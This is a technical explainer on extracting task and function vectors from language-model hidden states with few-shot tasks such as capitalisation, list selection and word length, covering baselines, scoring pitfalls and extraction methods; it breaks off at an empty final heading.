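# Finding task representations in language models with few-shot function tasks

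## What function-style tasks are and what is being looked for inside the model

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed). Researchers often study it on function-style tasks: small tasks with one fixed rule from input to output, such as capitalising a word, picking the last item of a list or giving a word's length. A prompt for such a task can be as short as this:

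```
cat → Cat
river → River
lemon → Lemon
stone →
```

A capable model continues with "Stone". The prompt contains no mention of capital letters, and the word "stone" alone gives no reason to use one, so something the model computes from the first three lines must affect what it does at the last arrow. This might be a compact representation of the rule, a vector that a researcher could extract and use elsewhere. But Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) point out in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the output could in principle be any function of the examples and the new input together. A model could compare the new input with the examples most similar to it, and then there might be no separate representation of the rule to find.

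The solved lines are demonstrations, the unsolved line is the query, and together they form a few-shot prompt. The query alone, "stone →", is a zero-shot prompt. Experimenters also use a shuffled-label prompt, which looks like the few-shot prompt but does not show the rule. They make it by reassigning the outputs at random, as in "cat → Lemon", "river → Cat", "lemon → River", followed by the query.

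Shuffled demonstrations still carry some information about the task, since every output in that example still begins with a capital letter. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, measured both baselines on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly after ten unshuffled demonstrations. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, answered 39.1% of these queries correctly after shuffled demonstrations and 5.5% with none. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, had already found a stronger version of this effect in classification and multiple-choice tasks, where random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all of their 12 models. Wrongly labelled examples still show the possible labels, the style of the inputs and the format. Comparing few-shot prompts with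 shuffled-label prompts therefore isolates the effect of pairing inputs with the right outputs, but does not measure the effect of anything else the demonstrations reveal.

### From the prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token position it keeps a vector (4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B) and revises that vector layer by layer. The running vector is the residual stream, or hidden state. Each layer contains a number of attention heads and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network), and all of them add their outputs to the vector. At the last position of the prompt, the update in layer ℓ is

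```
h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj
```

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m_ℓ is the output of the MLP block and a_ℓj is the output of attention head j. Since each layer only adds, the final state equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks contributed on the way, a sum that Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write out in full. This is convenient for experiments. A researcher can single out the contribution of one head, or add a vector from outside in just the way a head would.

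After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. In a successful run on the prompt above, "Stone" has the highest probability.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. An attention head adds a transformed, weighted mixture of hidden states from earlier positions to the hidden state at the current position. So any information about "cat → Cat" in the vector at the last arrow came through attention heads, and the search for a task representation often starts with them.

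### Two papers in October 2023

The approach comes from two groups who independently reported that one vector can replace the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues took the hidden state at the final arrow of a few-shot prompt and put it into a prompt with no demonstrations. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of a few attention heads and added the sum to the hidden state. With both methods, models began to perform the task on new inputs with no examples in the prompt. The two preprints went online on the same day, according to the project page for *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024).

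The names have caused some confusion. Hendel and colleagues chose "task vector", which already meant the difference between a model's fine-tuned and original weights. Todd and colleagues chose "function vector". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), which tries to build such a vector for understanding negated sentences, calls both kinds "function vectors". It is more useful to keep "task vector" as the general term for any vector taken from a model's activations as a candidate representation of a task, and "function vector" for one that sums the average outputs of selected heads.

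### What "the model represents the task" can mean

There are three different claims here, and they need different experiments.

The weakest claim is that someone could decode the task from an activation. A researcher trains a classifier on hidden states from capitalisation, plural and antonym prompts, then tests whether it can name the task behind a new prompt. Success shows that the information is present in a form that the classifier can extract. But a powerful enough classifier can extract a great deal. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation in several disciplines, gives the example that with a sufficiently complicated decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects. Researchers therefore prefer simple decoders, often linear ones, to approximate what the next stage of the system could read. Even a linear decoder can detect a by-product,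 such as the capital letters in the demonstrations, that plays no part in how the model reaches its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the distinction between information that can be decoded and information that the model uses among its principles, and cites models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require.

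A stronger, causal claim is that inserting the activation into a prompt without demonstrations makes the model perform the task. The two 2023 papers showed this. The causal claim does not automatically imply the decoding claim. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied 12 tasks in six models using mean-difference vectors (average activations on prompts with demonstrations, minus the average on prompts without). It tested whether adding the vector produced the right answer, and whether the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to intermediate hidden states, placed the right answer among its top ten tokens. With a pass mark of 10% on both tests, the vector worked and the lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the reverse happened in only 3. However, the lens was used to detect the answer, not the identity of the task. A small trained network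 also recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only the vector had worked, so part of the gap was due to the choice of decoder.

The strongest claim is that the model normally uses the activation when it is given demonstrations. Inserting a vector cannot establish this alone, because the vector may activate a pathway the model does not ordinarily use, and Nadaf points to earlier evidence of such dormant pathways. One remedy is to disable the candidate during an ordinary few-shot run and see whether accuracy falls. But Hu and colleagues note that later components can partly compensate for a missing head, so the size of the drop reflects this compensation as well as the head's contribution.

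Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector conflicts with the demonstrations. They gave a model examples of picking the last item of a list, but overwrote the state at the final arrow with the vector for picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time, even though the contrary examples were still in the prompt. When they combined an uppercase vector with next-letter examples, the model applied the uppercase rule 77% of the time. This is good evidence that the later layers take the rule mainly from that one state and do not go back to the examples. Because the whole state was replaced, the experiment doesn't show which part of it matters.

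Philosophers have proposed a similar standard. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about that property and the system uses this information to perform the task in question. The 2025 paper objects to judging this by a single task, arguing that a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks.

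### Why the tasks are so simple

With a task such as capitalisation, the experimenter knows the rule exactly and can predict what a vector for it should do to any word. Known rules also make it possible to build opposed pairs of tasks, such as first item against last item, that share the same inputs. A few lines of code can check the answers. Antonyms are harder to check. The word pairs that Todd and colleagues started from gave both "difficult" and "complex" as the opposite of "simple", so they had GPT-4 choose one and then verified the choice by hand. Simple rules also provide plenty of inputs, which the methods need because they rely on averages. Todd and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over 100 prompts per task, so that the effects of particular words tend to cancel out and what the prompts have in common remains.

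Findings from function-style tasks may not extend far beyond them. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single-token answers, and they leave open whether one vector would suffice for something like an arithmetic reasoning problem. There is also a selection effect, because Todd and colleagues did not pursue tasks on which a model could do no better than chance even with demonstrations. These included finding the alphabetically first word in a list (GPT-J) and capitalising the second letter of a word (Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters). The remaining tasks involve rules the model can already apply, so the demonstrations may need to supply only a short signal.

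### Recognising the task and carrying it out

To answer "Stone", a model has to infer that the rule is capitalisation and apply it to this word. Either can fail without the other. A model that answers every country with a city, but gives the wrong city for Burundi, has recognised the task but failed to carry it out.

Hendel and colleagues include this division in their hypothesis, T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)). Here T is the whole model, S is the set of demonstrations and x is the query. A compresses the demonstrations into a vector, and f applies that vector to the query. Todd and colleagues likewise hold that a function vector triggers a procedure located elsewhere in the model rather than performing the task itself. Some of Nadaf's results fit this view. In each of his six models, the vector tended to work best on tasks that the model already did well with no demonstrations and no vector (correlations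 of 0.72 to 0.87), which suggests that the vector activates an existing ability.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024) give a cleaner demonstration in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, using a model small enough to watch during training. They trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems in which each input had 16 numbers but only four of them affected the output. There were four possible groups of four, and recognising the right one made the rest of the problem much easier. Partway through training, the hidden states for one group had separated from the others, while the remaining three were still clustered together. The researchers then overwrote the states in layer 5 with another group's average. Swaps among the three clustered groups changed the error little, but swaps between one of them and the separated group raised it sharply. By the end of training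 all four groups had separated and every swap to a different group raised the error, so the model had learned to tell the tasks apart and to treat them differently at the same time.

The same paper has a counterexample. A transformer trained on several families of regression did well on three of them (linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression), even though its hidden states for the three overlapped heavily. Han and colleagues suspect that the model used one procedure for all three, and they found that it relied on many of the same attention heads for each. So a model can perform several tasks without keeping a distinct vector for each.

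"Task recognition" also has other meanings in this literature. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) use it in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* to mean both identifying a familiar task and applying what the model learned about it in training, which includes much of what counts as execution here. They contrast it with task learning, which means learning a new mapping from the examples. They tested recognition with random labels, and learning with arbitrary symbols in place of the labels. As models grew, accuracy stayed roughly flat with random labels but rose with symbols.

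Yang and colleagues use "task recognition" even more narrowly, to mean recognising the set of allowed labels. When they disabled the top 3% of task-recognition heads in Llama3-8B, the share of answers that came from the label set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but left most answers inside the set. On an open-ended task, writing film reviews with a given sentiment, vectors from the task-learning heads worked better than vectors from the recognition heads, the opposite of their result on classification. Capitalisation also has no short list of allowed answers, so a "task recognition head" found with sentiment labels may have little to do with how a model identifies capitalisation.

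## Choosing the tasks: string transformation, selection and length

Todd and colleagues built a suite of over 40 tasks and divided them into abstractive and extractive tasks. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that is not in the prompt, such as an antonym, a French translation, a capital city or the past tense of a verb. In an extractive task, the model has to pick out an answer that is in the prompt, such as the last item of a list or the one person that a sentence mentions. Some of the data came from existing benchmarks. The researchers made the simplest tasks themselves, and asked ChatGPT for a list of words to use in the capitalisation task.

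The division affects what counts as a good score. A model that copies a random word from the prompt will fail almost every abstractive item but will get a third of the items right when the task is to choose from a list of three.

The table below gives examples from three families of tasks. The string and length pairs come from the published data, as listed in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025). The lists in the selection examples are made up for illustration.

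| Family | Task | Example | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | Capitalise the word | peach → Peach | close to 0 |
| String | First letter, as a capital | remember → R | share of the commonest first letter |
| String | Second letter, as a capital | snake → N | share of the commonest second letter |
| String | Last letter, as a capital | quilt → T | share of the commonest last letter |
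| String | First letter, in lower case | RACE → r | share of the commonest first letter |
| Selection | First of three | plum, chair, river → plum | 1/3 |
| Selection | Middle of three | plum, chair, river → chair | 1/3 |
| Selection | Last of five | plum, chair, river, glove, lamp → lamp | 1/5 |
| Selection | The fruit among animals | horse, plum, owl → plum | 1/3 |
| Length | Number of letters | pelican → 7 | share of the commonest length |

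The task names are easy to misread. Todd and colleagues' appendix describes "capitalize first letter" as returning the whole word with its first letter capitalized. In Feucht and colleagues' input-output pairs, it returns a single letter, and a separate task called "capitalize" returns the whole word. Todd and colleagues' summary of tasks omits word length, but Feucht and colleagues include it among the tasks they took from that paper, with a digit as the answer. Anyone comparing results across papers should check the pairs.

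### Letters and tokens

A tokeniser converts text into token numbers before a language model processes it, so the model can't read the second letter of "snake" directly from its input as a person can. If "cat" is a single token, the model might receive the number 4937, and for "Cat" it might receive 21470 (both numbers are illustrative). The numbers don't show that the two words share their last two letters. Each number selects an embedding, a vector learned in training, so any information the model has about spelling must also come from training. A longer word such as "pelican" might be split into two tokens, "pel" and "ican", and its capitalised form might split in a different place.

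Models nevertheless learn a lot about spelling. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB trained linear probes (classifiers that separate vectors with one flat boundary) to detect whether a token contains a particular letter. The probes succeeded on GPT-J's embeddings, while earlier work had used non-linear probes. They also intervened on the embeddings and concluded that the model uses this information.

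More recent evidence separates what a model stores with a word from what it works out in response to a question. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, studied 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put each word into a sentence that contains no question about it, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.', and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the word itself. They also trained probes of the same kind at the end of a question such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. Their baseline, which they call a word-only floor, is the best accuracy of simple predictors that use only facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains, without their order.

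In every model, a word's first, last and most frequent letters could all be decoded above this floor from the word's own tokens. Much of this information was already in the embedding, before any layer. The embedding accounted for 73% of the margin over the floor for the last letter and a little over half for the first letter, where intermediate layers added the rest.

For length, by contrast, the probe at the word's own tokens did no better than a predictor given only the set of letters in the word. At the end of the question, after three solved examples, it beat that predictor by 38 percentage points. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the model computes length at the answer position. Their conclusion calls for some caution, because the set of letters already reveals a good deal about length (a word with seven different letters has at least seven letters), and because a non-linear probe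 might find more at the word's tokens. Still, the result suggests that a vector for the length task cannot just make the model retrieve a stored length for "pelican" and would have to start some further computation.

These findings show only what probes can decode from the models. Acharya and colleagues did not intervene on the models, and they leave open whether the models use this information.

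### String transformation

A model could turn "cat" into "Cat" by applying a rule about letters, or by using a link between the two tokens that it learned because they occur in similar contexts. It need not have memorised each link separately. Feucht and colleagues took hidden states for single words in Llama-2-7b and transformed them with the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy exact tokens. In the resulting space, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing", although accuracy on such participles was lower than they expected for such a simple task. If a similar constant difference separates lower-case words from their capitalised forms, adding it would capitalise a new word without any operation on its first letter.

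This explanation cannot hold for some tasks. Todd and colleagues point out that the antonym of an antonym is the original word, so adding the same offset twice would have to lead back to the start, which only a zero offset can do. Their argument does not apply to capitalisation, which runs in one direction. But one of the 33 tasks in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) switches case both ways (a → A and A → a), and no constant offset can do that either.

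Invented words are another way to test whether a model uses a rule or a memorised link, since it is unlikely to have learned a link between "blick" and "Blick". But the tokeniser may split "blick" into "bl" and "ick", and the model could then use a link between "bl" and "Bl". For single letters, there is no difference between a rule and a memorised link, because the rule that maps "a" to "A" is itself a table with 26 entries. The question for an experiment is therefore whether the link applies to whole words, pieces of words or single letters.

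The tasks that ask for one letter of a word have different shortcuts. A model that knew which letters "quilt" contains, but not their order, could name the last one correctly 20% of the time by guessing. It could do better by favouring common endings such as e and s. It may also be able to answer G for every word that ends in a token such as "ing", using that token alone. Second letters are useful partly because these shortcuts help less. Initials, abbreviations and alphabetical lists draw attention to first letters, but little in ordinary text does the same for second letters.

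The scoring can also introduce shortcuts. When an answer has several tokens, Todd and colleagues score only the first. If a tokeniser splits "Ostrich" into "O" and "strich", a model that outputs "O" passes, and the task becomes capitalising the first letter. *Instruction Induction* (2022), an earlier collection with first-letter and second-letter tasks, converts all outputs to lower case before scoring. This is harmless for its own tasks, but on a capitalisation task it would accept "cat" unchanged. Nadaf compares capitalised words case-sensitively, but for his first-letter task he checks whether the answer occurs anywhere in up to three new tokens. Taken literally, this check would let a model pass by repeating the word, since "cat" contains "c".

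### Selecting an item

In the extractive list tasks, the model has to select the item at a fixed position, or the only item of a given category, from a list of three or five words. Every item is a plausible output, so the chance baseline is 1 divided by the length of the list.

A model could return the last item by copying the most recent word before the answer, without representing the input as a list. The first item comes right after the marker that opens the query, so an attention head that detects the marker could find it. The middle item has no such cue, so it better tests whether a model tracks position.

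Todd and colleagues keep the list sizes separate, which creates another ambiguity. If every list has three items, "last" and "third" pick out the same word, as do "middle" and "second", so neither the demonstrations nor the score can distinguish the rules in each pair. Mixing lists of three and five items would distinguish them, because the third item is the last in the short list but the middle one in the long list.

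A less obvious problem with the category tasks is that a model can solve them without representing the category. Todd and colleagues put one word of the right type into each list and take all the others from a single second category, as in "horse, plum, owl". A model that picks the odd one out will always be right, even if it has never represented the category "fruit". Their suite includes some pairs of categories in both orders, such as "verb vs. adjective" and "adjective vs. verb", which makes it possible to check for this. A vector from one order should work equally well on the other if the model is using the odd-one-out rule, but should select the wrong type of word, or fail, if the model represents the category. Lists with words from three categories, such as "plum, hammer, owl", would remove the ambiguity because every word would be an odd one out.

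For their named-entity tasks, Todd and colleagues kept only sentences with exactly one person, one location or one organisation, depending on the task. This guarantees a single right answer, but if a sentence has no other names, a model can answer correctly by copying whatever has a capital letter.

### Word length and the value of a guess

A model can score well above zero on the word-length task without counting anything, because some lengths are much more common than others. Suppose a test set has the following distribution (the numbers are illustrative).

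| Letters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words | 3% | 10% | 18% | 22% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The majority-label baseline is the score of a model that always gives the most common answer:

```
baseline = max_y (n_y / N)
```

where n_y is the number of test items whose correct answer is y, and N is the number of test items. Here the most common answer is "5" and the baseline is 22%. This is more than twice the 10% that a model would get by choosing among the ten labels at random. Copying the label of the previous demonstration, if the demonstrations come from the same distribution, would be right 14.5% of the time (the sum of the squared shares).

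Suppose that inserting a vector produces the right length for 30% of words. That is three times the accuracy of random choice but only 8 points above always answering "5". With 50 test words, the standard error of the baseline is about 6 points, so the result could easily be luck. With 500 words, the standard error is slightly under 2 points, and the same result would be hard to attribute to luck.

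More lenient measures give guessing even higher scores. Always answering "5" is within one letter of the correct length for 57% of these words. A fixed ranking with 5, 4 and 6 at the top also scores 57% if the measure is whether the right answer is among the model's three highest-ranked tokens. A top-10 score is uninformative here, because a model that has identified only that the answer is a number in this range can put all ten labels in its top ten and score 100% without any information about the word.

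Nadaf ran into this problem with a different task, naming the colour of an object. His trained probes ranked the right colour in their top ten more than 82% of the time, but they did so by favouring common colours. He discovered this by training the same decoder on randomly reassigned labels as a control task, and discarded six apparent successes as a result.

A model can also guess a word's length from its number of tokens, without using its letters. Words that the tokeniser splits tend to be longer, so a model that answered "5" for one-token words and "8" for all others would probably beat the majority baseline. An experimenter can measure this effect by fitting a predictor that uses only the number of tokens and reporting its accuracy next to the model's. Two-digit answers cause a separate problem if the tokeniser splits numbers into digits and the experimenter scores only the first token.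 "10" and "11" then both become "1", so the model can be scored as correct without distinguishing these lengths.

### What to check before extracting a vector

The first check is whether the model can do the task from demonstrations. Without this check, a failed intervention is uninformative, because there may have been no task representation to extract. Todd and colleagues included a task in their search for important attention heads only if accuracy with ten demonstrations was higher than the majority-label baseline. For GPT-J, 18 abstractive tasks met this condition. The rule is lenient, because a model with 23% accuracy would pass in the length example above.

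Testing is better than relying on intuition about which tasks are hard. Before his experiments, Nadaf predicted that mean-difference vectors would fail on character tasks, with at most 5% accuracy on capitalisation and 20% on first letters. But accuracy on capitalisation was between 41% and 87% on the Llama and Gemma models, although it stayed below 9% on the Mistral models. Accuracy on first letters was between 36% and 78% across all six models. Only reversing a word stayed difficult, though accuracy reached 39% in one case.

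The competence check needs demonstrations because a zero-shot score can understate what a model can do. Acharya and colleagues found that without demonstrations, larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering, so the researchers drew conclusions about the models' own answers only from prompts with three examples.

Todd and colleagues also filter the test queries, keeping only those that the model can answer from demonstrations, and they report very similar results without this filter. But filtering can give misleading results when a task's answers are unbalanced. For example, if the task is to count the letters in a word and the model always outputs "5", it gets only the five-letter words right. After filtering, only those words remain, and any vector that makes the model output "5" will score 100%. Researchers who filter should recompute the baseline on the remaining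 queries.

Balancing the labels lowers the majority baseline. With equal numbers of words at each of the ten lengths, always answering "5" would score 10%. But balancing can create new shortcuts, as Acharya and colleagues found with the task of counting how often a given letter occurs in a word. They sampled words so that each count was well represented. Only fairly long words can contain a letter three times, so longer words in their sample tended to have higher counts. Guessing from length alone was right 44% of the time, compared with 31% for the majority baseline.

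They then rebuilt the task with equal numbers of examples for every combination of length and count. Two other shortcuts remained. About half of the examples with a count of three were about the letter e, and a word without repeated letters could only have a count of one. A predictor using only the second shortcut reached 59%. After they controlled for both, the word-only floor fell from 61% to 40%, and the probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models with three demonstrations, compared with only two on the original version. Guesses from the word alone had been so accurate in the first design that they hid information the models did have.

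For other tasks, the better baseline removed an apparent finding. When Acharya and colleagues left out the question about the last letter, the state at the end of a three-example prompt still seemed to keep half of the last-letter signal when measured from the majority baseline, but it kept none when measured from the word-only floor. The apparent signal was information about length and the letters present.

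Test inputs should also be new. If "cat" appears both in the prompts that produced a vector and in the test, success may reflect information about "cat" rather than the task. For word tasks, the experimenter can reserve some words for testing. This is harder for the tasks in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that take a single letter as input. A prompt with ten demonstrations and a query uses 11 of the 26 letters, so an average over many prompts will cover the whole alphabet unless the experimenter sets some letters aside.

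Reserving whole words for testing is not always enough either. Acharya and colleagues never used the same word to train and test a probe, but they acknowledge that a held-out word can end in a token that occurred in training. A probe trained on "walking" and tested on "singing" may rely on the shared token "ing" instead of information about how the word is spelled. Splitting the data by token would prevent this.

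The competence check ruled out the failed tasks mentioned earlier: choosing the alphabetically first word in a list and, for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, capitalising the second letter of a word. On the alphabetical task, that Llama 2 model and GPT-J both scored at chance, about 33% with three words and 20% with five.

It is not clear which step failed. To choose the alphabetically first word, a model has to infer the rule from the examples, retrieve the first letters of several words, compare them and return the word with the earliest one. It could retrieve the letters but be unable to compare them, or it could fail to infer that the examples call for a comparison. Stating the rule in words would help to separate these cases. Acharya and colleagues state the question in their prompts, and with three examples the largest of their models named the last letter of a word almost as accurately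 as the probes, which were right 99 to 100% of the time. Those models are newer than Llama 2 and the task is easier, so the two results do not conflict. But the 2023 failures were found in two models, and a researcher using a different model has to run the check again.

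## Extracting a task vector from the model's hidden states

Once a model can do a task from demonstrations, a researcher can look for the rule in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts its answer from this position. In a prompt ending with "stone →", the last token is the arrow. There are three common ways to extract a vector from this state. In the formulas below, h_ℓ(p) is the hidden state after layer ℓ at the last token of prompt p.

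### Replacing a single state

Hendel and colleagues designed their procedure to test their hypothesis that the model first compresses the demonstrations S into a vector θ and then applies θ to the query x. For this to be true, θ must not depend on the query, and the second step must not go back to the demonstrations. An ordinary run guarantees neither, because attention heads at the arrow have access to both the query and the demonstrations in every layer. The procedure enforces both conditions:

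1. Write a few-shot prompt with the demonstrations S and a dummy query x′, such as "plum", that differs from the test query.
2. Run the model and record the state at the final arrow after layer L.
3. Run the model on the test query alone and overwrite the state at its arrow, after the same layer, with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read off the predicted token.

```
θ = h_L([S, x′])
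h_L([x]) ← θ
```

Because θ comes from a prompt about "plum", it can't contain the answer for "stone". The second run has no demonstrations for the later layers to attend to. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this performed poorly.

They tested 18 tasks with single-token answers, covering letters and lists of letters, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. The seven models were GPT-J, three sizes of LLaMA (7, 13 and 30 billion parameters) and three sizes of Pythia (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion). Averaged over the tasks, the procedure kept around 80 to 90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% for the query alone. These averages conceal large differences between tasks, as the results for letters show (accuracy in per cent):

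| Task | GPT-J, query alone | GPT-J, vector | GPT-J, few-shot | LLaMA 7B, query alone | LLaMA 7B, vector | LLaMA 7B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of a list | 30 | 74 | 98 | 87 | 98 | 100 |
| Last of a list | 24 | 64 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Next letter | 16 | 100 | 86 | 3 | 94 | 88 |
| To upper case | 0 | 94 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| To lower case | 0 | 46 | 100 | 0 | 74 | 100 |

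The two-part account is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the task. If it were exact, the vector would always do as well as the demonstrations. GPT-J changed letters to lower case 100% of the time with demonstrations but only 46% of the time with the vector. On the next-letter task, the vector did better than the demonstrations in both models. The shortfalls may occur because the query token in a few-shot prompt also comes after the demonstrations, so its hidden states can contain information from them. The procedure discards this information because it keeps only the state at the arrow.

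Hendel and colleagues used three pairs of tasks to test what happens when the inserted vector conflicts with the demonstrations. Without the insertion, the model followed the demonstrations 92 to 96% of the time. The result was clearest for verb forms. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

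The list pair (first item versus last item) is weaker evidence than its 78% success rate suggests. Given only the query, the seven models already produced the first item 30 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Overwriting the state could therefore produce the first item by deleting the rule for the last item, even if the new vector contributed nothing. The other two pairs do not have this problem, because the models almost never produced an upper-case letter or an "-ing" form from the query alone.

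Accuracy on the inserted task also does not show whether the remaining answers followed the demonstrated rule or neither rule. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a more detailed test on a transformer trained on synthetic sequences. The test replaces the output of one attention layer with its output on a different sequence. It then compares the model's predictions with those of ideal predictors, which take the task from one sequence and the current state from either the same sequence or the other one. This comparison is possible because the correct probabilities are known for synthetic sequences, but not for English words.

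### Adding an average

Todd and colleagues began with a different procedure, which averages over prompts and adds the result to the existing state:

1. Collect N few-shot prompts for task t, with varying demonstrations and queries, that the model answers correctly.
2. Average the states at their last tokens after layer ℓ.
3. Run the model on a new zero-shot prompt and add the average to the state at its last token, after the same layer.

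```
h̄_ℓ(t) = (1/N) Σ_i h_ℓ(p_i)
h_ℓ([x]) ← h_ℓ([x]) + h̄_ℓ(t)
```

In GPT-J, adding the average layer-12 hidden state for antonyms gave 24.3% accuracy on zero-shot prompts. The average therefore had a causal effect, but accuracy was far below what demonstrations achieve. Across six tasks, adding the average at layer 9 raised zero-shot accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%, but it raised accuracy on shuffled-label prompts from 39.1% to 79.5%. The function vectors that Todd and colleagues built next reached 57.5% on the zero-shot prompts.

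The raw average has a problem that comes from the geometry of hidden states. They do not spread evenly around zero but share a large offset in one direction, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each state as

```
x_i = α_i f + b + v_i
```

where f is the feature of interest, b is the shared offset and v_i is whatever is particular to one text. Averaging makes the v_i cancel out but leaves b in place. In GPT-2 XL, averages over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories all favoured the same five tokens, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". When the researchers subtracted an average over general text, which approximates b, the vectors favoured words such as "enchanted", "interstellar" and "victorious".

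Jorgensen and colleagues then applied this correction to the six tasks in GPT-J. It raised zero-shot accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from capital cities and French translation, while antonyms, capitalisation, past tenses and plurals improved only slightly. The correction helped at only some layers, and the size of the offset did not predict which ones.

The uncorrected figure of 29.2% is about three times the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues measured with the same kind of vector. The difference seems to come mainly from the layer. Layer 9 works well for vectors built from attention heads but not for layer averages, so comparing the two methods there understates how well the averages work.

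### Subtracting a zero-shot average

The mean-difference method subtracts something closer to the few-shot prompts than general text:

1. Choose N queries and write each one twice, once after demonstrations S_i and once alone.
2. Average the last-token states after layer ℓ over each set of prompts, and subtract the zero-shot average from the few-shot average.
3. Multiply the difference by a scaling factor α and add it to the last-token state of a new zero-shot prompt.

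```
v_ℓ = (1/N) Σ_i h_ℓ([S_i, x_i]) − (1/N) Σ_i h_ℓ([x_i])
h_ℓ([x]) ← h_ℓ([x]) + α v_ℓ
```

Nadaf used 15 queries, with five demonstrations in each few-shot prompt. The same queries appear on both sides of the subtraction, so it removes much of the information about particular words, along with the shared offset.

However, it does not isolate the rule. The few-shot prompts differ from the zero-shot prompts in several ways at once: they contain examples, the examples show that the answer is one word and comes straight after the arrow, and they show the rule. As a simplification, suppose that each of these adds its own component to the average state:

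```
few-shot average  = b + e + o + t
zero-shot average = b
difference        = e + o + t
```

Here e stands for "there were examples here", o for "answer in one word" and t for the rule. A vector without t could still raise accuracy if the model can already guess the task from the query but tends to continue the text in some other way.

Nadaf's results on capital cities may be an example. All his prompts name the task, as in "The capital of {X} is", even when there are no demonstrations. Yet Llama-3.1-8B gave the right capital within five tokens only 8% of the time without demonstrations, and 84% of the time with five. The vector raised the zero-shot figure to 67%. Since the zero-shot prompt had already identified the task, the vector may have contributed mainly the instruction to give a city name at once. His baselines were zero-shot and few-shot prompts without a vector, so we can't tell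 from them whether the vector carried this instruction or a representation of the rule. The subtraction may also remove part of the rule itself when the prompts on both sides name the task.

Shuffled-label prompts make it possible to split the difference into two parts:

```
few-shot − zero-shot = (few-shot − shuffled) + (shuffled − zero-shot)
```

This equation holds exactly for the averages, without any assumption about components. The second bracket is the effect of having examples in the right format. A researcher can insert it alone as a control to measure how much a vector can improve accuracy without correctly paired examples. The gain could be large, since shuffled demonstrations alone helped GPT-J considerably. The first bracket contains only what depends on correct pairing. For capitalisation, however, the subtraction removes too much, because the capital letters in the shuffled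 outputs cancel along with the format.

The subtraction that best removes "there were examples here" and "answer in one word" uses correct few-shot prompts for other tasks, with the same template, the same number of demonstrations and answers of the same length:

```
v(t) = h̄(t) − (1/K) Σ_k h̄(k)
```

where k runs over all K tasks. The components b, e and o are the same for every task and cancel out. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) centres activations for concepts in this way, on the mean of the class means. It then also filters out directions along which the other classes vary more than the target class does.

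With only two tasks, the researcher can subtract one task's average from the other's. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) points out that centring both averages on an overall mean first gives the same result, because the overall mean cancels. When the "first item" and "last item" tasks use the same lists, subtracting the "last item" average from the "first item" average leaves the contrast between the two positions.

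| Average subtracted | What the vector still contains |
|---|---|
| None | Shared offset, presence of examples, answer format, rule |
| General text | Presence of examples, answer format, rule |
| Zero-shot prompts with the same queries | Presence of examples, answer format, the rule except for what the query already reveals |
| Shuffled-label prompts for the same task | The part of the rule that depends on correct pairing |
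| Few-shot prompts for other tasks in the same format | What distinguishes the rule from the average of the others |

A cleaner vector can get a lower score. Subtracting the "last item" vector from the "first item" vector removes anything about selecting from a list, so the result may do little in a zero-shot prompt. Shuffled-label prompts are a fairer test for such vectors because the prompts supply the format. Subtracting other tasks' vectors also removes whatever the rules have in common, such as copying part of the input if every task in the comparison does that.

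### Position, layer and strength

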